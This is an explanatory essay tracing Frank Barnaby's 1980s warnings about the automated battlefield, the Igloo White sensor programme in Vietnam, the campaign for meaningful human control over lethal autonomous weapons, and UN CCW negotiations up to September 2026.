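# Frank Barnaby's warnings about the automated battlefield and the later debate on lethal autonomous weapons

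## What did Frank Barnaby warn about in the 1980s?

Frank Barnaby (1927–2020) was a British nuclear physicist who left weapons research and spent most of his later career studying the arms race. In the 1980s he also wrote about the automated battlefield, where sensors, computers and guided weapons find, track and attack targets with little or no human action. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Automated Battlefield* (1986), he believed that warfare could become completely automated within 20 or 30 years, with machines and computerised missiles fighting without direct human intervention. He also asked whether such machines could tell combatants from noncombatants, and what sort of age would begin if people allowed them to kill.

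An American general had promised an automated battlefield in 1969, the United States had tried out much of the machinery in South East Asia, and a senator had objected that the sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children. Barnaby joined this debate in the 1980s, as microelectronics was making the machinery more capable.

### From Aldermaston to Minnesota

Barnaby worked from 1951 to 1957 at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston, Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, and then lectured at University College London for ten years. In the late 1960s he was Executive Secretary of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the danger of nuclear war. From 1971 to 1981 he directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes a yearbook on the world's armaments. He was then a guest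 professor at the VU University Amsterdam until 1985, when he took up a visiting chair in international relations at the University of Minnesota. He wrote about automated war during these years after leaving SIPRI. This work was a sideline, and SIPRI's 2020 obituary of him is mostly about nuclear disarmament and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with nothing on automated weapons.

Barnaby had come across the subject much earlier, though. The yearbook that SIPRI (1974) produced under his direction contains a 35-page chapter called "The automated battlefield", by John Stares and Carl Erik Tottie of the institute's staff. Barnaby did not write the chapter, so it is better evidence of his knowledge of the subject than of his opinions. In his preface to the yearbook, he wrote about military technology in general, which he described as "advancing extremely rapidly". He argued that new weapons brought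 periods of instability, and that one of these might coincide with an international crisis or an irresponsible leader.

SIPRI also followed the diplomacy of conventional weapons in those years. Its next yearbook (SIPRI, 1975) had one chapter on drones and another, by Malvern Lumsden, on the prohibition of "inhumane and indiscriminate weapons". Lumsden covered a 1974 conference of government experts at Lucerne and discussed incendiary weapons, fragmentation weapons, delayed-action weapons and "future weapons". In 1980 states concluded the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through added protocols. States have discussed autonomous weapons under it since 2014. The treaty's first protocols deal with undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, and incendiaries. These clearly overlap with the subjects of Lumsden's chapter, but showing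 that SIPRI's work influenced the treaty would take evidence from the negotiators themselves.

### Automatic, remotely piloted and autonomous weapons

A landmine is an automatic weapon. The victim sets it off through a fixed trigger, such as pressure, and the soldier who laid it takes no further part. A remotely piloted vehicle has a person at the controls throughout. In the vehicles SIPRI described in 1974, a pilot on the ground or in another aircraft steered in real time with the help of a television camera. SIPRI used the word "drone" more narrowly than people do now, for an aircraft that flew itself according to pre-programmed instructions.

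An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An aircraft that flies without a crew or a pilot's constant attention is not an autonomous weapon if a person still decides when to attack. The computer scientist Sharkey (2009) gave the example of the American Predator and Reaper aircraft, which could navigate and search for targets, while an operator thousands of miles away decided when to fire. He contrasted them with planned robots that would locate and destroy targets on their own.

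The line between automatic and autonomous is harder to draw. Each part of an automated battlefield may be simple, such as a buried microphone, a computer that matches signals to a stored pattern, or an aircraft that releases its bombs at given coordinates. But if each part triggers the next, the whole system selects and attacks targets without anyone's intervention, even though no single part does. An automated battlefield can therefore raise the same problem as an autonomous weapon without containing anything that looks like a robot soldier.

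Under the law of war's rule of distinction, attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the combatants and military objects. Recognising a shape is not enough to apply this rule, because a man with a rifle may be surrendering and a man with a metal tool may be a farmer.

### The electronic battlefield in Vietnam

On 14 October 1969 General William Westmoreland, then Chief of Staff of the US Army, described the future of ground war at an army association's luncheon in Washington. He said data links, computers and automated fire control would locate, track and target enemy forces almost instantly, and the army would be able to destroy anything it located. He thought the United States should be no more than ten years away from this battlefield. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing Paul Dickson's book on the subject, called the speech "the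 biggest nightmare of all". But on another occasion, in remarks SIPRI also quoted, Westmoreland said that he did not foresee "pushbutton" warfare just around the corner, and that tactical decisions would still need human judgement.

Barnaby was extrapolating from equipment the United States had already used. Under the Igloo White programme (1967 to 1972), aircraft dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. The sensors picked up sound or ground vibration and sent radio signals to aircraft overhead, which relayed them to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. There, two IBM computers turned the signals into patterns of activity. An assessment officer who recognised a target called up a sketch of the road on a screen, and the computer moved the target along it as new signals arrived. The centre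 then ordered an air strike. The F-4 Phantom's onboard computer guided the aircraft to the designated point and released the bombs.

That Phantom had a crew, but machines already did the navigating and bombing. A person, the assessment officer in Thailand, judged that a string of signals was a target. SIPRI thought Igloo White was the one American system in the war that fully matched the concept of an automated battlefield, because machines could in theory have carried out every phase.

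It did not work very well. The North Vietnamese usually learned to counter a new device within months. Water buffaloes carrying containers of petrol reportedly passed for tanks, because the sloshing sounded like the fuel in a tank's reservoir. A bag of urine could fool the "People Sniffer", a chemical detector for human bodies. The sensors failed to report some 600 North Vietnamese tanks that reached the south, probably because bulldozers working on the trail had drowned out the noise. SIPRI called the results a "mixed success" and blamed both the principle behind the system and the haste of the Americans, who had put much of the equipment into use without adequate testing.

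### How the system worked, and where people left it

Barnaby returned to the subject in 1982 with "Microelectronics in War", a chapter in a report to the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the long-term future of society. The report, *Microelectronics and Society* (Friedrichs and Schaff, 1982), brought together writers from several disciplines to examine how chips would affect work, business, poor countries and many other areas, including war. Barnaby's second chapter, "Microelectronics and War", appeared in a narrower collection, Tirman's *The Militarization of High Technology* (1984), alongside essays on semiconductors, trade and the Pentagon's dealings with industry. The book followed two years later.

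According to a bookseller's description of *The Automated Battlefield*, Barnaby thought these developments pointed towards war fought entirely by machines: better surveillance and target acquisition, automated command and communications, increasingly intelligent missiles, and highly destructive conventional warheads. Together they form a chain, similar to one that the 1974 SIPRI chapter had examined in detail. The chapter's examples show what each step involves and what happens to the people in the chain.

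Surveillance and target acquisition means finding the enemy and fixing their position closely enough to shoot at. In the early 1970s a typical ground sensor detected a walking person at about 30 metres and a vehicle at about 300, so armies needed large numbers of them. Combining different types helped identify what was moving. If a vibration sensor and an exhaust-gas detector both reacted, the object was probably a vehicle. If a diesel-fume detector did not react, the vehicle probably ran on petrol and was therefore light. According to the bookseller's description, the commanders Barnaby described would use unmanned aircraft, satellites and underground sensors. Such systems replace the human scout, which changes what anyone can know about the target but not necessarily who decides whether to attack it.

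Automated command and communications can remove people from the decision to attack. Human operators still made the choice in most systems of the early 1970s, but SIPRI noted that a computer could instead respond to a recognised pattern by sending the coordinates straight to a ship, an aircraft or a missile for immediate attack. This required no new invention, only a decision to connect the computer's output to the weapons. The centre in Thailand also received more information than it could handle, so designers wanted computers to discard whatever was insignificant before an officer saw it, which would take part of the decision away from the officer. SIPRI treated this filtering as a military problem, because it was hard to write a program that ignored trivial signals without also ignoring an enemy's surprise move.

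Intelligent missiles create a second point at which a person can drop out, because the more of the search a missile takes over after launch, the less anyone needs to have seen the target beforehand. Guided weapons of the Vietnam period mostly depended on someone who could see the target. An airman or a soldier on the ground held a laser beam on it, or a pilot locked the weapon's television camera on to its image. Other missiles homed in on heat or radar signals. Prototypes of missiles that did more of the searching soon existed. *War and machines*, a discussion of a book by the theorist Manuel De Landa, describes a drone called BRAVE 3000 that flew into enemy airspace, provoked a radar station into switching on, and then homed in on the signal. A radar station is easy to identify by its signal, but soldiers give off no signal that marks them as soldiers.

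*Conventional warheads.* The last link makes up for errors in the others, because an army that knows a target's position only roughly can use a weapon that covers a wide area instead of a precise one. The American CBU-24 cluster bomb scattered about 600 bomblets over a strip one kilometre long and 300 metres wide, and each bomblet threw out about 300 steel pellets. Critics of the electronic battlefield argued that commanders would be tempted to use such weapons more freely against moving targets whose positions a computer had only calculated. SIPRI replied that a sensor reading in real time might be a better basis for action than a late report from a reconnaissance patrol, though it accepted that indiscriminate attacks might have occurred.

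In the bookseller's description, human commanders watch mechanised drones on video screens and plan their strategy from what the sensors report, but there are no soldiers in the field and so no direct confrontation between human beings. The description leaves open whether a commander would still approve each attack. Publishers Weekly's phrase "no direct human intervention" suggests that nobody would by the end of the process Barnaby foresaw.

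Menrva Books (1987), in its listing of the paperback, attributes a growing interest in military robots to increasingly lethal weapons, which had left people less able, physically or psychologically, to face the battlefield. On this account, the machines that replace soldiers then make combat even more lethal. SIPRI had put more weight on money, reporting in 1974 that a remotely piloted strike aircraft was expected to cost about $300,000, against more than $15 million for a modern fighter.

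### The forecast

Barnaby's "20 or 30 years", counted from 1986, meant some time between 2006 and 2016, and no fully automated war had taken place by the end of that period. Publishers Weekly worded his forecast as what "could be made" to happen. He was predicting a capability, which he hoped states would choose not to use. He wanted them to adopt a non-provocative defence, able to repel an invasion but poorly suited to launching one.

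Barnaby's predicted date was later than that of Westmoreland, who had expected an automated battlefield by about 1979. His prediction was still much bolder than the conclusion SIPRI had published while he was its director. Stares and Tottie did not expect a fully automated battlefield on Westmoreland's scale in the foreseeable future, for practical reasons. North Vietnam could hardly jam American signals or challenge American aircraft, but an industrialised enemy could do both. Radio frequencies in Europe were crowded. They also doubted that anyone could program a computer to control supporting fire for an attacking army, which moves and improvises. They expected armies to automate selected tasks, with complete automation only in restricted areas and more likely in defence than in attack. They worried in particular that a border system that fired automatically might hit foreign territory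 or foreign troops in peacetime because of a computer error.

The biggest change by 1986 was in computing. By 1984 the Pentagon was already writing about completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles for reconnaissance and attack. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the proposed missile shield known as "Star Wars", had also made computer control of weapons a public controversy, and Barnaby covered it in his book. Jacky was another critic. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects his articles from 1985 to 1987, beginning with one in *The Atlantic* on why software would be a serious problem for the missile shield. Jacky argued there that the computing might not work, whereas Barnaby assumed that, at least on the battlefield, it would work well enough for armies to rely on it.

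### Soldiers, civilians and the "new barbarism"

Others had raised Barnaby's concern about telling combatants from noncombatants at least sixteen years before he published it. In July 1970 Senator William Proxmire told the US Senate that "the sensors cannot discriminate between soldiers and women and children". He feared that dropping explosives over wide areas could wipe out whole villages. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper, called this the first publicly audible dissent in a long article hostile to the programme. Few in Congress had known enough about the programme to object. It had no budget line of its own, and estimates of its cost so far ranged from under $1.7 billion to $3.25 billion.

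A Senate subcommittee held three days of closed hearings that November. Major General John Deane conceded that a sensor would not show whether the people near it were enemies, unless a microphone happened to pick up a revealing conversation. He said that commanders had to rely on their knowledge of where friendly forces were, and that the commanders he knew would not fire if they had doubts. This is a somewhat persuasive defence of Igloo White, but not of a fully automated system, which would remove the commander who might have doubts. The Emerald's article made much the same point with heavy sarcasm, that the automated battlefield was attractive because it did away with the need for military intelligence and good will.

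The engineering supported Proxmire's point. SIPRI explained that a magnetic sensor reacted the same way to a soldier's rifle and a civilian's spade. An army could give its own troops devices that transmitted an identifying code, but probably not every one of them, much less a civilian population. Yet SIPRI suggested that automation might even improve an army's ability to distinguish soldiers from civilians where machines and human senses worked closely together, and that indiscriminate fire was seldom militarily worthwhile anyway. It saw the danger in using technology to replace human senses, over long ranges and with very destructive weapons. On that view, the problem is partly technical, and better sensors would reduce it, especially if a person also checked their readings.

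Publishers Weekly reports that Barnaby also asked whether the world would enter an age of "new barbarism" by allowing machines "to kill humans with nonchalance and without regret". This worry would remain even if a machine identified every combatant correctly, because it would still kill without regret and people would still have allowed it to. One reply is that such a machine would also lack hatred and panic, and that soldiers who had all of these feelings killed civilians in Vietnam. That is a fair answer to the claim that emotion reliably restrains soldiers. It is less effective against Barnaby's question as the reviewer phrased it, because that wording attributes the barbarism to the world that permits the killing, not to the machine.

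A similar idea had appeared by 1972. The Emerald's article imagined war as a spectator sport, with football fans at half-time listening to the sounds of a real person walking through the jungle and then ordering the strike that killed him. The fans are indifferent but still give the order, whereas Barnaby was asking about killing that needs no one's order at the time. The article also described, in the same mocking tone, a form of organisation in which "only machines can be held responsible for their own actions". Publishers Weekly does not list responsibility for mistaken killings among the problems Barnaby discussed.

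## How did the demand for "meaningful human control" arise, and does it match Barnaby's concern?

The campaign against autonomous weapons began about twenty years after Barnaby's book, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In August 2007 Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote in *The Guardian* about the first armed ground robots in Iraq. In the extracts published in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), he warned of a world "where robots decide who, where and when to kill", feared an arms race, and called for international legislation and a code of ethics. Sharkey (2008) repeated the call for legislation in *The grim reality of robots at war*, published in a newsletter for scientists.

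American plans worried Sharkey more than the robots already in use. By his count in 2009, four to six thousand robots were on the ground in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly disposing of bombs and searching caves, and only three of them were armed. But the US military wanted a single soldier to be able to start a large robot attack from the ground and the air, and one soldier cannot steer several robots at once. Remote control also cost more and needed more support staff. Sharkey therefore expected the military to remove the operator for practical reasons, whatever it thought of the ethics.

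In 2009 Sharkey and other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Its mission statement only proposed discussing whether to ban machines from deciding to kill, but its 2010 Berlin Statement declared it unacceptable for machines "to control, determine, or decide upon the application of force". The Berlin Statement added that at least one person must be responsible and legally accountable for every such decision. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the committee did not endorse, explains the thinking behind the statement. The essayist, who had presented the statement's first version, saw it as a new principle that did not need to be derived from existing law. Almost everyone found the idea of machines deciding to kill abhorrent, and the essayist hoped this revulsion would drive a global movement.

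Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic brought the case to a wider public in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, which called on states to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to UNA-UK (2018), a member of the campaign, the coalition wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using these weapons, and a new treaty to keep the use of force under meaningful human control.

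### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent through an argument about British policy. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons control and helped found the campaign, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. A year later, its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) examined a promise that a defence minister, Lord Astor, had just made in Parliament: "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

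The Ministry of Defence's own 2011 doctrine made this promise look doubtful. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises any attack. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fired based on its own sensor data. It considered this legal if the system could properly assess distinction and the other rules of war. Article 36 objected that a bare promise of "human control" ruled out almost nothing, because somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to support a treaty requiring it. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported that Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, said at the campaign's launch that without an explanation of the promise Britain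 risked "sleepwalking into an acceptance of fully autonomous weapons".

The phrase was slightly older. The ICRAC essay, from about 2012, mentions in passing that some weapons act too fast for "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, also find references to human control in earlier documents, but they credit Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate. Others soon took up the phrase, including Human Rights Watch, whose *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) used it in defining fully autonomous weapons.

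As the phrase spread, many people dropped "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that speakers might now mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. These are quite different demands. An officer who can switch a weapon off has some control over the system but may know nothing about its next ten attacks.

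### What the control requires

Article 36 set out three minimum requirements for meaningful human control in April 2013. The operator and those planning the attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to further attacks that each require a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

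That November, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) applied the idea to sensor-fused weapons, which armies already had. A commander fires one over a chosen area, where its sensors search for a match to a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The weapon strikes the first match, and the commander cannot choose the target after launch. The commander's control therefore depends on how narrowly the programmers have described the target, how large the area is and how long the weapon searches. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there, weigh the risk to civilians, and suspend or cancel the attack if necessary. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) puts "predictable, reliable and transparent technology" first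 in its list of requirements. This makes sense, because good information about an area is of little use to a commander who cannot tell what the weapon will do there.

The assessment officer in the Igloo White programme would have struggled to meet this standard because he knew his targets only as patterns of sensor signals.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general account with two conditions. Under "tracking", a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If its commander would hold fire because a school bus had arrived, the weapon must hold fire too. Under "tracing", the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. This account is less strict than Article 36's in that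 a system could in principle meet both conditions with nobody watching at the moment of attack. It is stricter in that a weapon that cannot respond to the school bus fails even if a well-informed person launched it.

The United States uses a different standard. A 2012 Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the January 2023 revision kept this wording. The revised directive's definition of autonomous weapons, quoted in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025), matches the usual one, so the American standard can allow a weapon that picks its own targets. A commander who thinks carefully before releasing such a weapon has exercised judgement, even if nobody can call it back afterwards.

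Britain took a similar position in 2022, when it said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. In *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the admission that a limit was needed but complained about the lack of detail. "Meaningful" is also imprecise, but Article 36's version comes with a list of requirements against which people can check a particular weapon.

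### An illustration: the same sensor in different places

A hypothetical example shows why Article 36 cared so much about the area a weapon searches. Suppose a weapon's seeker, which looks for targets, recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones. It searches a district containing 10 military and 190 civilian vehicles. On average it will select 9.5 military vehicles (95% of 10) and 9.5 civilian ones (5% of 190), so half of its targets will be civilian even though it classifies 95% of each kind correctly.

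With M military and C civilian vehicles, the civilian share of the targets is 0.05C / (0.95M + 0.05C). This share depends heavily on C, which varies with the location, not the seeker.

| Setting (illustrative) | Military vehicles present | Civilian vehicles present | Military selected | Civilian selected | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district | 10 | 190 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
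| Small area around a military column | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Town with one military vehicle | 1 | 199 | 0.95 | 9.95 | 91% |
| Whole district, with a seeker that mistakes only 1% of civilian vehicles | 10 | 190 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 17% |

Cutting the number of civilian vehicles in the area from 190 to 38 would protect civilians just as well as cutting the seeker's error rate from 5% to 1%. The commander has to know roughly what is in the area, though, and the longer the weapon searches, the more likely other traffic is to drive in. The calculation also leaves out how real error rates would change from place to place.

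Sharkey made the same point in 2009 about a real weapon, the American BLU-108, which releases four warheads that look for hot objects of a certain height. Over a civilian area it would destroy buses, cars and lorries. He thought only accurate human targeting kept it legal. The BLU-108 covers a radius of about 820 feet, whereas a mobile robot could roam until its fuel or battery ran out. Sharkey thanked Richard Moyes, then at the charity Landmine Action, for pointing him to the BLU-108. Moyes later worked for Article 36, which built its own argument on the same kind of weapon.

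Even a seeker that never mistook one type of vehicle for another could attack a protected civilian object, because, as Article 36 pointed out, the same object can be a lawful target at one time and place and protected at another. People are even harder to classify. Sharkey noted that the law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer little to work with. He gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Attackers must also weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage, and he knew of no way to measure the two on a common scale.

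These arguments about distinction do not lead directly to a ban. The ICRAC essay concedes that people also misjudge figures in the shadows, and that a robot able to recognise someone carrying a weapon might kill fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof. The essayist thought that if such errors were the main objection, the sensible policy would be to regulate autonomous weapons and introduce them slowly until they were good enough. To justify a permanent ban, the campaign needed an objection that would still apply to an accurate machine.

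### Killing without anger or regret

Barnaby had raised such an objection when he asked about machines that kill without regret. The roboticist Ronald Arkin sees the lack of emotion as an advantage. He argued in 2013 that designers can build robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment", which would not become angry or frustrated by events on the battlefield (quoted in Renic and Schwarz 2023, *Crimes of Dispassion*). Soldiers also make honest mistakes. *Crimes of Dispassion* cites an analysis that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. Some other defenders of these weapons add that machines could spare soldiers the psychological harm of killing.

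Renic and Schwarz accept that passion causes atrocities, but reply that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. They argue that systematic killing devalues its targets, because it puts people into fixed categories and ignores whatever might show that a particular person should be spared. One of their cases comes from the Vietnam War, which also produced Igloo White. American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and troops treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a possible enemy. An autonomous weapon would similarly classify people by how closely their data resembled a statistical pattern, and it could find patterns where none exist.

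Renic and Schwarz also argue that such systems erode the moral agency of the people doing the killing, drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 work. Kelman identified three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. First, an authority approves the killing, so those who carry it out feel less need to judge it for themselves. Second, routine breaks the work into small technical tasks, which leaves few moments to stop and think. Third, the killers come to see their victims as less than human. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three, with the computer's apparent superiority partly replacing a commanding authority.

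This is a good answer to the claim that removing emotion makes war more humane in general. A machine without emotions that is given a bad description of the enemy will apply it to everyone who fits, whereas at least some soldiers would refuse. The argument is less convincing as a prediction that autonomous weapons will behave worse than armies do now. In the historical cases people did the killing, and Renic and Schwarz themselves say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to the mass murders of the twentieth century. Arkin's case has a similar gap, because it depends on well-designed machines with good rules.

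A related argument concerns the dignity of the person attacked. The legal scholar Christof Heyns, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, wrote that the targets of such weapons have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". A missile from a piloted drone may do the same physical damage, so the objection has to be about how the decision to attack was made. Many people seem to share the unease. Article 36 cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55% opposed autonomous weapons, with the highest opposition among active-duty troops.

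### When human control is only nominal

Article 36 chose the word "meaningful" because a person can be present and still control very little. Roff and Moyes gave the example of someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, which most people would agree is not real control. The harder case is a trained operator who has plenty of information but still cannot judge what the machine recommends.

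Air defence provides the best evidence, since its operators have worked with automated systems for decades. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied these systems in 2021 and found, as Renic and Schwarz report, that operators may lack a "sufficient level of situational awareness to make meaningful judgements". Operators may also understand too little about how the system selects and ranks threats to question its choice or abort the attack. The ICRAC essay describes a similar problem with the American Patriot and Aegis systems, which leave people only seconds to decide. It says that operators have often failed to stop a mistaken attack, with deadly results. A well-documented tendency called automation bias makes this worse, because people defer to a computer's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it.

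Air defence is unusually fast, and an operator watching a slow vehicle for an hour has a much better chance of noticing a mistake. But armies want autonomous weapons partly because they are fast, and the more an army uses that speed, the less time it leaves for the control that Article 36 wants. In 2021 the American general John Murray asked whether a person could choose which robots in a swarm to engage, which might take a hundred separate decisions, and whether a human needed to be involved at all.

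The ICRAC essayist would make an exception for guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or another inhabited place. Crews would keep these guns switched off until a warning came, supervise them continuously and be accountable for failing to intervene. The exception is reasonable, though it allows firing decisions too quick for the control the campaign demands in other cases.

A nominal operator also makes accountability harder, because it is tempting to blame the one person who was there. Sharkey said it is hard to assign responsibility for a wrongful death because a long chain of people stands behind any robot, from the manufacturer and programmer to the generals and the operator. Punishing the robot would be pointless, he said, like threatening a washing machine. Deane Baker, a defender of autonomous weapons whom Renic and Schwarz discuss, replies that people always make the decision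 to kill, because they choose to use the weapon and it reflects their intent. Baker's argument works reasonably well for a weapon that follows a fixed, simple rule. Renic and Schwarz answer that engineers have to train AI systems as well as program them, so the people who deploy such a weapon may not know what it will do.

Having a person in control does not guarantee a good decision either. According to the journalist Seymour Hersh, whom Sharkey cites, CIA operators of a Predator drone mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden in 2002. They fired a missile and killed three people, later reported to be local men collecting scrap metal. But investigators could at least ask identifiable people what they had seen and why they fired.

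### Barnaby and the campaign compared

The table compares Barnaby's concerns, as Publishers Weekly and other descriptions of his book report them, with those of the campaign and the scholars who followed. Neither Sharkey's 2009 article nor Article 36's November 2013 paper cites Barnaby, though both have notes.

| Issue | Barnaby in the 1980s | The later campaign and scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Telling combatants from noncombatants | Asked whether machines could do it | Asked the same, and proposed limits on target descriptions, area and time |
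| Killing without regret | Asked whether it would bring a "new barbarism" | Argued that it devalues the target and erodes the killer's moral agency |
| The human role | Foresaw war without direct human intervention | Demanded meaningful human control over each attack |
| Accountability | Not among the problems the review lists | Required people to answer for every attack |
| Dignity of the target | No separate argument in the review | Objected to machines deciding a person's death, even accurately |
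| Bias | Not mentioned in the review | Warned of false patterns in data and of operators who defer to computers |
| Remedy | Non-provocative defence | A treaty banning fully autonomous weapons |

Meaningful human control addresses Barnaby's worry about noncombatants fairly well. It requires somebody to know what is in the target area and to call off the attack if civilians are at risk. It does less to prevent killing without regret, because a commander could meet all of Article 36's requirements and feel nothing about the people who die. It would also permit much of the battlefield Barnaby described, with commanders at video screens and no soldiers in the field, as long as a well-informed person decided on each attack.

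## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons done since 2014?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty, and the states willing to discuss one took the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By late 2026, CCW members had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and some general rules for using them. They had not agreed on whether the rules should be legally binding, and in November they gave themselves two more years to work on the text.

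### A treaty that works by consensus

The CCW's main text is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules. A member has to follow only the protocols it has joined. The CCW has 128 members, but only 111 states had joined its protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. People often cite that protocol, adopted in 1995, as a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon.

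Members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. A state that is happy with the present rules can simply keep objecting, which forces the states that want a result to keep offering it concessions. Objections can also stop a meeting before it reaches the subject. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers, and that the members ended up meeting informally.

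The case for consensus is still serious. Japan's government has argued that rules on these weapons will be effective only if the states with advanced technology help write them. South Africa, which wants a negotiated instrument far more than Japan does, also warned in 2026 against moving the talks elsewhere.

### From expert meetings to a draft text

The talks began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts. In 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group first met in 2017. It is open to all members and works by consensus.

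In 2019 members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should review new weapons for legality. The principles also include not hampering peaceful uses of the technology. They add no prohibitions and do not define an autonomous weapon, which helps explain why all members could accept them.

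The Sixth Review Conference in 2021 ended without progress towards binding rules. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked such rules. Two years later, members gave the Group the more practical task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase allowed states to work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty.

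The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, produced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as delegations argued over it. The Group held 30 days of formal meetings on the text over three years. In September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them members of the CCW.

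Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and further ones in 2024 and 2025. These resolutions do not bind states and cannot create a CCW protocol, but they give states outside the CCW a say, and few governments have voted against them.

### The two-tier approach

Most proposals for new law now follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The best-known version comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained, and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, the location and the duration of use, and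 would require people to supervise the weapons and be able to step in.

The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from how they work. The ICRC points out in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. If they also cannot foresee how it will behave, they cannot judge beforehand whether an attack would be lawful.

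The ICRC makes a longer case for banning weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The danger is to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers, all of whom the law protects. Police forces might also adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Criminals or armed groups could acquire the weapons too. The ICRC's proposed wording covers any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty.

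For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects may be lawful targets only temporarily. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carries troops for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status is much less likely to change, so if the user judged it a lawful target at launch, that will probably still be true when the weapon finds it.

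### What the Group agreed in September 2026

The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report's description of lethal autonomous weapons systems is close to the usual definition of autonomous weapons, but it expressly excludes any system where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. It would therefore presumably not cover a drone that steers itself for the last kilometre towards a vehicle its operator has picked out.

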